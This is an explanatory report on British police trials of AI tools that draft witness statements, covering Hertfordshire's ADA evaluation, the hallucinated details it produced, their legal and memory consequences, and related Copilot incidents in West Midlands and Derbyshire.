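The evaluators asked what the people involved thought of ADA, how its statements differed from officers' own, and whether it reduced officers' workload. The evaluators could not observe ADA in use because the force had paused the trial. They interviewed three officers who had used it, along with senior officers, staff who had helped introduce it and a representative of Anathem. The force's own evaluation team selected the interviewees, and the evaluators did not speak to any victims.

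The evaluators also analysed 22 statements, 14 by ADA and eight by officers. Most came from test interviews and a few from closed cases, where ADA could generate a second version to compare with the officer's original. Microsoft Editor, the checker built into Word, counted errors and calculated how easy each statement was to read. A second program, the Multi-Dimensional Analysis Tagger, counted grammatical features to identify whether each text most resembled a conversation, a press report, an academic paper or another kind of writing. The evaluators used averages from the force's control room for officers' time.

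### Fewer grammatical errors, longer words

| Average per statement | ADA | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 3.86 | 8.75 |
| Concision errors | 1.24 | 3.75 |
| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Characters per word | 4.62 | 4.10 |
| Flesch reading ease | 53.1 | 63.1 |
| US school grade level | 10.4 | 10.99 |

All of these differences except the grade level were statistically significant. ADA made fewer than half as many grammatical errors as the officers, and most of its spelling errors were American spellings. But its statements were harder to read. On the Flesch scale, which typically runs from 0 to 100, a score of 60 to 70 counts as plain English. The officers' average fell in that range. ADA's was lower but still above 45, the legal minimum for some American insurance policies.

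The Flesch formula starts at 206.835, then subtracts 1.015 points for each word in the average sentence and 84.6 points for each syllable in the average word. Compared with the officers' statements, ADA's shorter sentences raised its score by about eight points, but its longer words lowered it by about 18. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's examples of these words include "consciousness", "expulsion" and "resistance". ADA also wrote that an attacker "ceased his attempt", where most people would say he stopped.

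For two interviews, the evaluators published scores for both ADA's statement and the officer's. Editor flagged ADA's versions for lack of clarity 10 and 15 times, and the officers' versions once each. ADA used the passive voice in 14.7% and 24.5% of its sentences, compared with 6.2% and 3.5% for the officers. Passive sentences could matter in a witness statement because they can leave out who did something, as in "the phone was stolen".

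The second program classified ADA's statements as academic prose six times as often as the officers', and never classified ADA's as conversation. It compared the texts on six aspects of style and found significant differences in two. ADA's statements were denser with information and connected facts less closely to the situation in which they arose.

The program detected no significant difference in narrative style, although officers had complained that ADA narrated events badly. Both can be true, because the program identifies narrative by features such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and a statement can have many of these and still put events in the wrong order.

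Officers' statements varied more than ADA's on every measure, as expected from a group of different authors. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird predicted that tools like ADA would make statements more uniform, with fewer very poor ones and fewer excellent ones. They judged that ADA's first version was below the average standard of the officers they compared it with.

These scores are weak evidence of whether the statements were true, because Editor can detect errors such as a missing comma but can't check whether a witness really mentioned a knife.

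### Two accounts of one assault

The evaluation includes three disguised excerpts from one domestic abuse interview, each in ADA's version and the officer's. The officer dated the assault to Sunday 18 February 2024, while ADA wrote only "a Sunday morning". ADA wrote that the man was angry because the victim had locked a phone he wanted to look at. The officer wrote that he became aggressive when the victim refused to give him money, and that he then tried to take the phone.

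The accounts also differ on the violence. ADA wrote that the man attempted to strangle the victim, whereas the officer wrote that the man put his hands around the victim's neck but did not squeeze. The evening before, the man had taken tablets and the victim had called 999. ADA wrote that the man took the phone from the victim's hand and disconnected the call, whereas the officer wrote that the man knocked it out.

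Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimated that a diligent officer might rework half of ADA's text in this example. They questioned whether an officer under time pressure would check what had happened to the phone.

The evaluators did not report which version matched the recording. Officers also make mistakes when they record what witnesses say, so ADA may have been right about the phone and the officer wrong. The evaluators mainly compared ADA's writing with officers' writing. Checking each draft against its transcript, as Milne and colleagues did with handwritten statements, would have produced an error rate for ADA.

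### Details nobody had given

The clearest evidence of inaccuracy is a log of errors kept during ADA's development. One draft described a woman as being of "average height and brown hair", although the witness had not described her. Another described a man as tall and stocky with "a known history of violence", none of which came from the interview. ADA also added that a threat occurred at around 18:00, when the witness had not mentioned a time.

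In its longest invention, ADA wrote that a relative's house where a witness had stayed was in a quiet residential area, that the weather had been clear and that nothing had obstructed the witness's view. *Annual report 2025*, from the Centre for Policing Research and Learning, the Open University unit behind the evaluation, says ADA also invented what an offender was wearing.

Officers normally try to obtain a description of the suspect, the time and how well the witness could see. Witness statements often contain these details, so a model that generates likely text may add them when they are missing from the interview. Officers writing statements by hand have made similar additions.

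The log can't show how common such inventions were. The evaluation quotes samples from it but doesn't give the number of drafts they came from. Users could also record only the errors they noticed, so any false detail plausible enough to escape notice would be missing from the log. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that the developers had removed hallucinations "to a great extent" as the work went on, but expected some risk to remain. They were most concerned about subtle errors that an officer in a hurry would miss.

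Interviewees also said that ADA commonly left information out. Omissions can be harder to catch than invented details, because the officer has no false sentence to question and must either remember what is missing or go back to the recording.

### Weaker writers gained most

Officers who found writing difficult were the most enthusiastic and reported saving the most time. One officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings and believed that ADA also improved the quality of the statements. Typing notes had previously taken so much concentration that, with ADA, this officer could pay more attention to victims and build a better rapport with them.

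Skilled writers gained less from ADA and spent longer correcting its drafts. One officer found that editing a disjointed statement in a complex case took longer than writing it from scratch would have. Another said that, at ADA's current stage of development, a police officer "produces the best witness statement".

The interviewees nevertheless agreed that only experienced officers should use ADA. One said that nobody with less than two years' service would use it. They reasoned that an officer has to know which evidence an offence requires to ask the right questions and notice what the draft lacks. An experienced investigator with dyslexia might therefore be an ideal user. But a new recruit who struggles to write would benefit most from the drafts and be among the least able to check them.

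Some interviewees feared that officers would lose the skill of taking a statement, which they would still need if the technology failed. Officers also often learned to use ADA during three to six months on the video response team, then could not keep practising because it was not available on the shifts they returned to.

With only three users in the sample, these accounts can suggest who might benefit but can't establish how large the benefit would be.

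### More work per shift

The online magazine DESIblitz reported a claim that ADA would save officers an hour a day. The control room's figures instead showed an increase of 54 minutes per investigation when officers used ADA, with six more minutes on the video call and 48 more on paperwork. For incidents that turned out not to be crimes, the call took two minutes longer and the paperwork 12 minutes longer.

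Across all incidents, ADA added an average of 18.5 minutes. Officers completed 2.37 to 3.71 incidents per shift, depending on the month, so Walley and Glasspoole-Bird calculated that ADA would add 43 to 67 minutes to a shift.

Most of the users the evaluators interviewed, however, thought ADA had sped up the preparation of statements. One explanation is that it produced a draft within minutes, but checking it took much longer. The figures date from the earliest stage of the trial, when officers were still learning to use the tool and helping to develop it. There were few ADA incidents, and cases varied widely in complexity. The evaluators added that a longer call could mean an officer was taking more care to get all the relevant information. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how a finished product would perform, but they do not support the claimed saving.

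Only 11% of the video calls required a statement, which limited how much time even a much faster tool could have saved. The video calls themselves saved more, taking an average of 43 minutes of officer time, compared with four hours and 18 minutes for an incident that officers attended in person.

ADA also created work after the interview. Some interviewees described a second round of checks, not included in the official process, before the file went to the CPS. Each case generated extra transcripts and drafts for disclosure, and the Centre for Policing Research and Learning later described redacting this material as costly. One officer predicted that the CPS would not cope with more statements, so faster drafting would only move the bottleneck. Developing ADA had taken the equivalent of two full-time officers, not counting supervision by senior officers.

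### What the evaluation cannot show

The results apply to ADA's first version and to domestic abuse interviews held over video. These interviews are a demanding test because victims may describe several incidents spread over a long period and mention many people and places. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected ADA to perform far better in simpler cases such as shoplifting, but suspected it would be less useful there because a template or basic automation might work just as well.

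The evaluation also does not show how ADA's statements would have fared in court. Most of its comparisons pooled statements from different interviews, so some of the differences between ADA and the officers may reflect the cases rather than who wrote the statements. Comparing two statements from the same interview avoids this problem, but the evaluators could do so only a few times. They acknowledged that they needed more of these comparisons and that the pause had prevented further ones.

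The evaluators also had ties to the force. Their work was part of a project for which Hertfordshire had won a grant, and their research centre's chair, Nick Caveney, is an assistant chief constable in the force. Their conclusions were unfavourable to the tool and show little sign that these ties influenced them.

### Why the trial never resumed

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that the first version had not proved the concept, but they supported further work on the second. They recommended that Hertfordshire monitor how long officers spent checking drafts, involve the CPS more closely and consider starting with simpler offences. At one point, the trial was on hold but due to resume soon for serious crime cases, according to News Minimalist's *Police pilot AI tool for victim statements faces criticism from rape survivor*, a summary of a Daily Mail report.

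Instead, the force's executive ended the project. The Centre for Policing Research and Learning reports that the decision was informed by the evaluation's findings on the hallucinations, the additional checking and redaction, and resistance within the criminal justice system to AI-written reports. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (August 2026) also lists Hertfordshire as a force that tried such a tool and stopped using it.

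No one seems to have evaluated the second version. The Open University promised further reports as ADA improved, but its project page now marks the work as complete and lists only the March 2025 study. It is therefore unknown whether the checking page officers had requested would have prevented any of the errors.

The Centre for Policing Research and Learning credits the evaluation with helping to persuade the CPS and the NPCC to develop a joint procedure for introducing AI into criminal justice. The evaluation also went to the NPCC's lead on AI, who commended the force's work. Murray held that role, so he very probably knew about ADA's invented details well before he told other forces to stop using similar tools in 2026.

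The NPCC's AI team then nominated Hertfordshire for an award in a new category called "Falling Forward", for forces that take a calculated risk and share what they learn when a project runs into trouble. The force deserves some credit, because few others have let outsiders publish such a detailed account of a drafting tool's faults.

### Objections from victims and others

A rape victim from Dartford, in Kent, asked how anyone could trust that the tool "was taking down what has been said", according to DESIblitz. She said that victims give the police their most personal information on trust, and that the use of AI would put her off. There is no indication that she took part in the trial. However, a tool that discouraged victims from speaking to the police would do harm even if its statements were accurate.

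Peter Bleksley, a former Metropolitan Police detective, objected that policing depends on people and intuition and is not an exact science. He also worried about AI replacing officers. In Hertfordshire, an officer still conducted the interview and checked ADA's draft, and the people who spoke to the evaluators did not expect ADA to threaten jobs.

The force defended the trial and still planned to continue it at that stage. News Minimalist's *Police trial AI tool for victim interviews raises concerns over trust*, which summarises a report in the Mirror, says that police believed the tool would help officers concentrate on asking better questions. Anathem does not appear to have replied publicly to the critics.

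Consent is a further difficulty. Officers told victims about the AI, but *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* questions whether someone in distress can properly agree to its use, and whether victims understand that the transcript may contain mistakes or that someone could later check their evidence against it. Some officers thought victims felt "more seen and heard" when the officer was not typing, while a colleague pointed out that engagement had not been a problem before. The evaluators did not interview victims, which is a serious gap because only victims could have settled these questions.

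### Newer tests in Essex and Kent

The most substantial recent British test is of Draft One, a product from the American company Axon that drafts reports from audio recordings. Essex and Kent Police described their trial to Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2026) on 3 June, three days before Murray's intervention became public. By then, 82 testers across the two forces had worked with 560 AI-generated reports. They were using Draft One for officers' simple arrest statements and to speed up reviews of digital material, but not in live cases.

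In a separate check, the forces had Draft One write reports on 20 past cases. They found no hallucinations, though the reports left out exhibit references and information about victims and witnesses when the audio did not mention them.

This is encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to rule out a serious problem. Even if one in seven of Draft One's reports contained an invention, a sample of 20 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The 560 reports would be much stronger evidence if someone had compared each of them with its recording, but the minutes do not mention such a comparison. They mention feedback from officers, gains in efficiency and any hallucinations the testers identified.

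The forces also reported that transcript accuracy had risen from 70% to 93% after feedback to Axon. They did not say whether these figures were the share of words transcribed correctly.

The committee wanted more rigorous checks. It suggested that an officer not involved in the original footage watch it and then assess the report, and that the forces record how often officers changed a draft. The system did not keep the AI's drafts at the time, so nobody could see afterwards what an officer had corrected. Essex was working with Axon to change this.

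None of this testing covered statements by victims or other witnesses. Arrest statements are a simpler task because the officer dictates or checks an account of their own actions and can recognise an invented detail from memory, whereas with a victim's statement the officer is checking someone else's memories. The committee warned that testing in one area does not apply to all areas, and advised the forces to test Draft One separately before extending it to victims and witnesses.

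### How researchers are trying to measure accuracy

Researchers outside police forces have begun to examine the accuracy of such tools more directly. *From Weapons to Events* (November 2026) tests AI on video from officers' body-worn cameras and criticises earlier assessments for concentrating on whether officers accepted a tool and how much time it saved. The study uses an F1 score to measure how well AI identifies events. This score combines the share of reported events that happened with the share of real events that the AI found. On recordings with shouting or crowds, the scores ranged from 37.8 to 49.7 out of 100. A video interview in a quiet room should be easier, but the results suggest that police should also test drafting tools on difficult recordings.

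In *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, the forensic psychologists May and Milne argue more broadly that police are bringing AI into investigations quickly and "without acceptable scientific standards". They want AI to meet the standards that researchers already apply to investigative interviewing. Milne also led the study of handwritten statements.

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) presents a system that drafts reports from error-filled transcripts of body-worn camera recordings. It includes safeguards intended to ensure that officers review and edit each draft before submitting it. Officers must still catch the system's mistakes, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* expresses doubt that they can do so reliably.

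*Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (2026) criticises existing summarisation systems for aiming mainly at fluency or at matching the wording of a reference text. Its alternative, CASPER, summarises testimony under three headings (the event, the facts, and descriptions of the people involved) and has the model revise its output repeatedly. Separate headings could make omissions easier to spot, but a heading for descriptions could also lead a model to invent one, as ADA did with the woman's height and hair, unless the developers let it leave that section blank.

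## How can a wrong detail in a statement change a case?

A wrong detail can make a case look stronger or weaker than it is. Calder and colleagues are concerned both with cases that wrongly go ahead and with cases that wrongly stop. The effect of a mistake depends largely on whether anyone notices it, and when.

### If nobody notices

Suppose a man tells an officer that a woman pushed him over outside a station, took his phone and ran. He doesn't describe her, and the officer forgets to ask. An AI tool drafts his statement and adds that she was of average height and had brown hair, much as ADA did in Hertfordshire. Police have a blurred CCTV image and a brown-haired suspect who denies the robbery.

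The man signs the statement, and the file goes to a prosecutor. The CCTV image might not have justified a charge on its own, but now the victim's description seems to support it. The description fits so many women that a careful prosecutor should give it little weight, but in a borderline case even that may be enough to justify a charge.

The error may already have affected the investigation. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) point out in *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* that a false detail can lead police to overlook evidence that contradicts it and pay more attention to evidence that fits. The error could also help a guilty suspect. If the robber was blonde, the invented description would seem to rule her out, and the prosecutor might choose a lesser charge or none.

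Once the prosecution has served the statement, the defence lawyer uses it to judge the strength of the case and advise the client on whether to plead guilty. The lawyer can't tell which details came from the victim. If the evidence looks strong, an innocent client may plead guilty, partly because an early plea normally brings a shorter sentence. Calder and colleagues cite Ministry of Justice figures from 2025 in which 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases ended in a guilty plea. After a guilty plea there is no trial, so nobody questions the witness about the details in the statement.

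The description may also pass into the case summary, which the prosecutor can rely on at sentencing. A wrong hair colour would hardly affect a sentence, but another detail ADA invented, that a man had "a known history of violence", easily could. Calder and colleagues warn that such errors could make a sentence too harsh or too lenient. The errors could then enter the risk assessments that influence an offender's prison category and, later, parole decisions. By then, few people would have a reason to check the original interview.

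Calder and colleagues expect the danger to be greater where defendants have fewer safeguards. Under the Single Justice Procedure, for example, one magistrate decides a minor case from the papers in a closed court, with no witness present to correct the statement.

### If someone notices

The officer may spot and delete the description before the man signs. That corrects the statement, but the faulty draft still exists. Calder and colleagues argue that police should list it on the schedule of unused material, where the defence would learn of it. A defence barrister could then suggest that the man first described a brown-haired woman and later changed his account.

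The man would answer, truthfully, that he never described her. If police kept the recording, the prosecution could use it to prove this, and the point would probably fail. Without the recording, the jury would have to choose between his word and a document that police produced on the day of the robbery.

The rules on keeping such drafts predate the technology. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020), investigators must retain material. The code has long covered draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version, as the Health and Safety Executive reminded its inspectors in a 2003 bulletin reproduced in *Investigation*. In *Southwark Practice Note No.1* (2024), Southwark Crown Court asks prosecutors to list on form MG6C any witness statements they do not use as evidence. The CPS also expects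 disclosure officers to inspect, view or listen to everything that may be relevant, which would include the audio.

Calder and colleagues also report that there is "no consensus" on how to treat the intermediate material an AI tool produces, which seems to conflict with their advice to list the faulty draft. One possible explanation is that a complete draft of the man's statement looks like the kind of document the code describes, while the status of transcripts, partial drafts and other by-products is less clear. If there is a long series of versions, the defence could also argue that police kept revising the account until it suited them.

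The mistake may instead be discovered at trial. The man testifies that he never saw the robber's hair, but his signed statement describes it. Defence barristers must promote their client's interests within the law, which includes questioning a witness about such inconsistencies. The man may then seem careless or untruthful even though he is honest, and the jury may doubt the accurate parts of his evidence. The prosecution could lose the trial as a result, even though the detail helped it obtain the charge.

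### When can a judge exclude the evidence?

A defence lawyer who discovers the invented detail in time can normally make the prosecution call the man as a witness by objecting to the use of his statement under section 9. Persuading a judge to exclude the evidence is harder.

Under section 78 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, a court may exclude evidence the prosecution plans to use if admitting it would make the trial too unfair. The court considers all the circumstances, including how police obtained the evidence. The CPS's *Confessions, Unfairly Obtained Evidence and Breaches of PACE* describes this as a discretion to exclude evidence that would otherwise be admissible.

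Judges in England and Wales can admit evidence despite police misconduct. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Key facts checklists*, a summary for law students, the key test is whether what happened before the trial threatens its fairness. Doughty Street Chambers' *The exclusion of unlawfully obtained evidence* contrasts this with the United States, where judges exclude evidence almost automatically when officials infringe a defendant's constitutional rights. A judge in England or Wales weighs competing interests and may decide that a direction to the jury is enough.

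In the robbery case, a judge would probably let the man testify, since he could correct the error himself and the defence could question him about it. The argument for exclusion would be stronger if he had died and the prosecution wanted to read his statement to the jury, and stronger still if police had deleted the recording. A judge can exclude an invented detail only after someone discovers it. Section 78 applies only to prosecution evidence, so it would not prevent the defence from using the rejected draft.

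### Seventeen risks in four categories

Calder and colleagues considered 15 tasks that police could give to a language model within the next five years, from redacting documents to generating witness statements. They identified 17 risks and illustrated them with 42 examples of what could happen to a case. They divided the risks into four categories based on what people can observe about a tool.

| Category | What could go wrong | Risks |
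|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Missing, added or inaccurate content; outdated information; unsuitable style; misunderstood dialect; bias; uncertainty over what to do with drafts | 7 |
| Inputs | Poorly designed prompts; attacks through prompts; leaks of sensitive information | 3 |
| Evaluation | No agreed right answer to compare the output with; no agreed tests | 2 |
| Systems engineering | Inconsistent performance; unrecorded versions; a supplier that closes; errors passed between tools; no suitable expert witness | 5 |

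They expect codes of practice to deal with most of the engineering risks eventually. They regard others as fundamental, including inaccuracy, missing or added content, and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. Better technology should make these less common but will not eliminate them.

Leaving out a detail can do as much damage as inventing one. If the man had mentioned a tattoo on the robber's hand and the draft left it out, an innocent suspect without a tattoo would lose the fact most likely to clear her. Calder and colleagues add that officers also leave details out, and that using a tool might make people more alert to omissions.

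The exact words of an insult or threat, including any swearing, can help to prove an offence such as assault. The safeguards that stop a language model from producing offensive text may remove or soften those words. The court may also need to know exactly what an officer said during an arrest, for instance if the defendant is charged with resisting a police officer.

Lost emotion is harder to connect to a particular legal test, but it could still influence a prosecutor who has only the written account. A frightened victim may seem detached if a tool turns a halting, tearful interview into even prose. Calder and colleagues warn that a model could also reproduce language that blames victims, which it might pick up from its training data or from officers' statements.

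A tool may misinterpret a dialect word for a person, a drug or an illegal activity. The draft may also misrepresent children, people with learning difficulties, neurodivergent people and those who speak English as a second language. If they then give evidence in their own way, it may differ from their statement and make them seem unreliable. Calder and colleagues are especially worried about people who are vulnerable for more than one reason, such as a trafficking victim with limited English.

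A tool could also make honest officers look dishonest. If it made several officers' statements about one incident almost identical, a defence barrister could compare two of them in front of the jury and suggest that the officers had colluded. It also seems possible that officers who had colluded could blame the software for the similarity.

When one tool uses another's output, an error in a translation or transcript can spread to the statement and then to the case summary. May and Milne say it is still unknown whether the distortion grows as information passes through several AI systems.

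Calder and colleagues did not measure how often any of this happens. They reasoned from what is known about language models and criminal procedure, and from a few real incidents, including ADA's invented description. They paid little attention to benefits, and said in a footnote that they had in effect produced a "crib sheet for defence lawyers". Their list is useful for deciding what to test, but it can't show that AI drafts are worse than the statements officers write themselves.

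### Why a witness may sign a false detail

The man in the example has a chance to catch the error before he signs. Psychologists have found several reasons why he might not.

May and Milne describe memory as a process of reconstruction that can be distorted by details a person encounters after an event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. *(Choice) Blind Justice*, by Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018), describes a classic experiment in which people saw a car at a stop sign and were later told that it was a yield sign. Many then remembered a yield sign. Even small changes in wording can distort memory. According to Noba's *Eyewitness Testimony and Memory Biases*, a psychology teaching text, people were more likely to say yes when asked whether they had seen "the broken headlight" than "a broken headlight". Children and older adults can be even more susceptible than the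 young adults who take part in most studies.

A draft statement may be particularly persuasive because the witness believes it records their own words. Sagana and colleagues tested how well people check such a record. They showed 101 people, almost all students, a short film of an attempted assault and had each type a statement. The researchers secretly changed up to four details, then asked the participants to reread their statements and answer questions about them.

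Participants noticed about 75% of the changes when they did this within half an hour or after two days. After a month they noticed only 37%, or 54% including those they mentioned when later asked whether anything had been altered. One change gave a bystander red hair. Of the participants whose statements contained it, 80% noticed within half an hour, 58% after two days and 30% after a month. These groups were too small to show a reliable trend for that detail.

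This was a fairly easy test, since the participants had typed the original statements themselves and the researchers only replaced details. A witness checking an AI draft is reading wording that isn't their own and may have to spot an addition. Sagana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment closer to this situation, in which researchers transcribed people's accounts, changed some details and added new ones. Detection fell from 55% after a day to 27.5% after two weeks.

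How the witness checks the statement also matters. In another experiment, people looking for mistakes caught 72% of the alterations when they read the statement aloud, but only 15% when they listened to the experimenter read it. This is an important weakness because police sometimes read statements back to witnesses, including over the phone. AI drafting has one advantage here, because a draft produced within minutes lets witnesses check it while they still remember the interview clearly.

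A witness who misses an error in their statement can come to remember the event differently. Cochran and colleagues describe a study in which people watched a slideshow of a theft and answered questions about it. The researchers then showed them altered versions of their answers, so that someone who had reported a green jacket might see a blue one. When the participants answered the questions again, their memories had shifted towards the altered versions.

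In a second experiment, participants picked a thief from a line-up, and the researchers later showed some of them a different face and presented it as the one they had picked. More than half did not notice. Of those, 54% changed their choice when they saw the line-up again, compared with 13% of those who had noticed. Part of this gap may be because people with better memories were more likely to notice the switch. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes a similar effect in a live experiment with no delay or distraction, where most people who missed a change to their own account were influenced by it when they later recalled the event.

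Witnesses often reread their statements before a trial, which may take place many months after the crime. The man in the robbery case could also read about the brown hair, come to picture it and describe it sincerely in court. His evidence would then match his statement, so the defence would have no inconsistency to question him about. Only the recording could show that the description came from the software.

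A warning about AI errors might not help much. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that warned participants noticed sooner, but not more often, when researchers had switched the face they had chosen. That study was about identifications, so warnings could work better for written statements.

There is some direct evidence that AI chatbots can distort the memories of people they talk to. In *Conversational AI powered by large language models amplifies false memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime, and some then answered a chatbot's questions, five of which were misleading. The chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as a survey. ADA did not question witnesses, so these figures do not apply to it, but they would be more relevant if police let AI conduct the interview.

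The officer's memory is also an imperfect check. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested how well people remember whether an idea was their own or came from AI. They were right 92% of the time when they had worked without AI, but only 38% when AI supplied the idea and they developed it themselves. The study did not involve police or witnesses, but it suggests that an officer who has edited an AI draft may struggle to say months later whether a detail came from them or the AI.

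### Officers invent details too

An officer working without AI could have caused the same problem. Milne and colleagues compared 15 handwritten statements with recordings and found that one included the words "Brown hair", which the witness had never said. They suggest that officers may confuse one witness's account with another's, or add something to make a statement more plausible. Officers may also remember best the details that fit what they expect from such an event.

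*When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements* (Walsh, Areh and colleagues, 2022) tested the process under better conditions. Thirty investigators from a small British law enforcement agency each interviewed a mock witness who had watched a short video of a crime within the previous two hours, then wrote the witness's statement. The investigators had received refresher training the week before, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience.

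On average, the statements were 87% accurate compared with what the witnesses had said, counting omissions as errors. The least accurate statement scored 52%, and only one matched its interview completely. None of the witnesses challenged the mistakes when the investigators read the statements back. When Walsh and colleagues included the witnesses' own errors about the videos, about 23% of the details were wrong or missing.

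Investigators with better interviewing skills produced more accurate statements, but length of experience made no difference. Years of service may therefore be a poor guide to who can safely check a draft, which casts some doubt on the view in Hertfordshire that only experienced officers should use ADA.

Older studies found larger omissions. Milne and colleagues cite an experiment in which statements written straight after an interview contained about two-thirds of what the witness had reported. In an American study, 13 police investigators left out 68% of the information from a mock interview, and 40% of what they omitted was relevant to the crime. In 20 real interviews with children, supposedly verbatim notes lacked a quarter of the important details.

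In the 1990s, The Independent reported on research by a police inspector named McLean, who found four occasions, in three interviews, when police recorded the opposite of what the witness was saying. McLean thought officers sometimes did this to make an account more plausible. Police have also made deliberate changes on a much larger scale. They altered 164 statements about the 1989 Hillsborough football stadium disaster, according to Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?*

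In *Examining inaccuracy police reporting interrogation*, officers who reported on mock interrogations left out much of the pressure they had put on suspects. People who read these reports were more likely to wrongly judge suspects guilty than people who read full transcripts. The task was short and the stakes were low, but prosecutors and defence lawyers also make important decisions from police summaries.

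No published figures allow a fair comparison between these human error rates and ADA's. A tool that works from a full transcript might omit less than an officer working from notes and memory. But a fault in a popular product could affect statements in every force that uses it, whereas an officer's bad habit affects only that officer's cases.

Milne and colleagues and Walsh and colleagues both favour recording witness interviews, whoever writes the statement. Police in England and Wales routinely record interviews with suspects but usually rely on written statements for adult witnesses not considered vulnerable. A force using a tool like ADA would already record these witness interviews, but it would still have to keep the recordings.

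## In which known cases did police use AI-written material?

The software named in reports of police misusing AI in England and Wales is usually Copilot, not a specialist drafting tool such as ADA. Officers in the West Midlands used Copilot for research and reported a football match that never took place. In *R v Gibson*, an officer used it to write a victim personal statement intended to secure a longer sentence. Two Derbyshire officers are also under investigation over their use of AI.

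### A football match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 in the Europa League. Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which included the police, had to consider whether to let Maccabi's supporters attend, and West Midlands Police sent it a report on the risk. According to Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026), officers used Copilot while gathering evidence about Maccabi's previous European matches. Copilot cited a match against West Ham United that had never happened. The match went into the police report, and Maccabi's supporters were later banned from the Villa game.

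Accounts differ on how Copilot produced the match. Newswav's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* says an AI search found social media posts about it, whereas Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision* calls it a hallucination. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Craig Guildford* (2026), Jones referred to the force's use of AI "in generating fictitious data". These accounts may be compatible, because an assistant that searches the web can misread a post and present the result as fact. Either way, an officer could have found the mistake by looking up Maccabi's past fixtures.

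The force took a long time to work out where the match had come from. On 24 November, Jones (2025) wrote to the chief constable, Craig Guildford, and mentioned media coverage of the force's intelligence. A week later, Guildford appeared before the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office and policing. *Police chief admits misleading MPs after AI used*, an online post, quotes the hearing. Paul Kohler MP asked whether the force had done "an AI search" and simply put the result in its report. Guildford answered "No, not at all" and said the force had made a very comprehensive assessment.

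He denied again on 6 January that the force had used AI. Steerpike, a political column in the Spectator magazine, quotes him as attributing the mistake to "one individual doing one Google search".

Guildford corrected this in a letter to the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, dated 12 January 2026 and published two days later. He wrote that he had learned the previous Friday that the "erroneous result" came from Copilot. He apologised, but said he had honestly believed the Google explanation, which others had given him, and had not intended to mislead MPs.

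If so, the chief constable took more than five weeks after an MP asked him specifically about AI to learn how his force had obtained the information. An officer in the witness box could have the same difficulty tracing the source of a disputed detail in a statement, and would have much less time to do it.

The false match was probably not the only reason for the ban. According to westmidlands.news, the advisory group considered the fixture high-risk because of previous unrest. Computing describes the decision as only partly informed by Copilot. In the published extracts from his letter, Guildford blames Copilot only for the nonexistent match, although Newswav's headline implies that he blamed AI for the ban.

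It is also unclear what the police report claimed about that match. Thorne writes that Copilot referred to disorder there, which would have made Maccabi's supporters seem more dangerous. But the same article describes the match as an earlier one between Maccabi and Aston Villa, so the article is not reliable on the details. If the police report mentioned only that Maccabi had played West Ham, the error would have added little to the case for a ban.

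The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined the force's wider assessment of the Villa match and its advice to the council's group. It published its report on 14 January, and Jones confirmed to Parliament that the report mentioned the fictitious data. Shabana Mahmood, then Home Secretary, called the report "damning". She told the House of Commons that she no longer had confidence in Guildford but could not dismiss him. He retired later in January. The force's intelligence had attracted attention before anyone knew about Copilot, so the force would probably have faced criticism even without the invented match.

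The police report was advice to a council group, not evidence in a criminal trial, so nobody had to sign a declaration that it was true. The mistake is still relevant to court statements because the people who were supposed to check the report missed it. Thorne distinguishes between reading AI output to see whether it looks reasonable and comparing it with the original evidence. A European match between two real clubs looks reasonable, so only the comparison would have revealed the error.

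Asking Copilot where it had found the match might have helped, but only if an officer then checked the source. Commsrisk, a website about risk in the communications industry, gives this advice in its article on the affair. If Newswav is right about the social media posts, Copilot could have cited a real source that was wrong. Thorne also warns that an AI system's explanation of how it reached an answer may be generated text rather than a reliable record of what it did.

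### Two investigations in Derbyshire

Derbyshire Constabulary approved Copilot for its officers in May 2025. They were allowed to use it for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but not to enter operational, sensitive or personal data, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). In practice, the data restriction ruled out using Copilot to draft a statement from a witness interview, because almost any interview about a crime contains personal information.

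By mid-June 2026, the force had opened a criminal investigation into one of its officers. In a statement published by Police Professional on 15 June, the force said the officer had allegedly used AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". It was working with the CPS and had made no arrests. It did not name the officer or describe the suspected misconduct in detail.

The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice. To prove it, prosecutors must show that a person's act tended to interfere with the course of justice and that the person intended it to. An officer who carelessly overlooked a hallucination would not normally be guilty.

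Newspapers soon reported more serious allegations. AI Brief, summarising the Financial Times, says that an unnamed person familiar with the matter accused the officer, a detective, of asking AI software for documents slanted towards the outcomes police wanted. These allegedly included briefings for prosecutors and victim impact statements (also called victim personal statements). Several rape convictions were under review. Irish Legal News' *England* gives a similar account, also from unnamed sources.

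The force's June statement supports the claim that it is investigating the use of AI to create evidence, but does not reveal what the detective asked the software to write. The more damaging claim that the detective wanted biased documents comes from anonymous sources and remains unproven.

If the allegation is true, a slanted briefing could have led a prosecutor to bring a charge that a fair account would not have justified, and a slanted victim personal statement could have lengthened the sentence. The reviewers need to establish which documents prosecutors and judges relied on, and whether the information in them came from victims and other real evidence.

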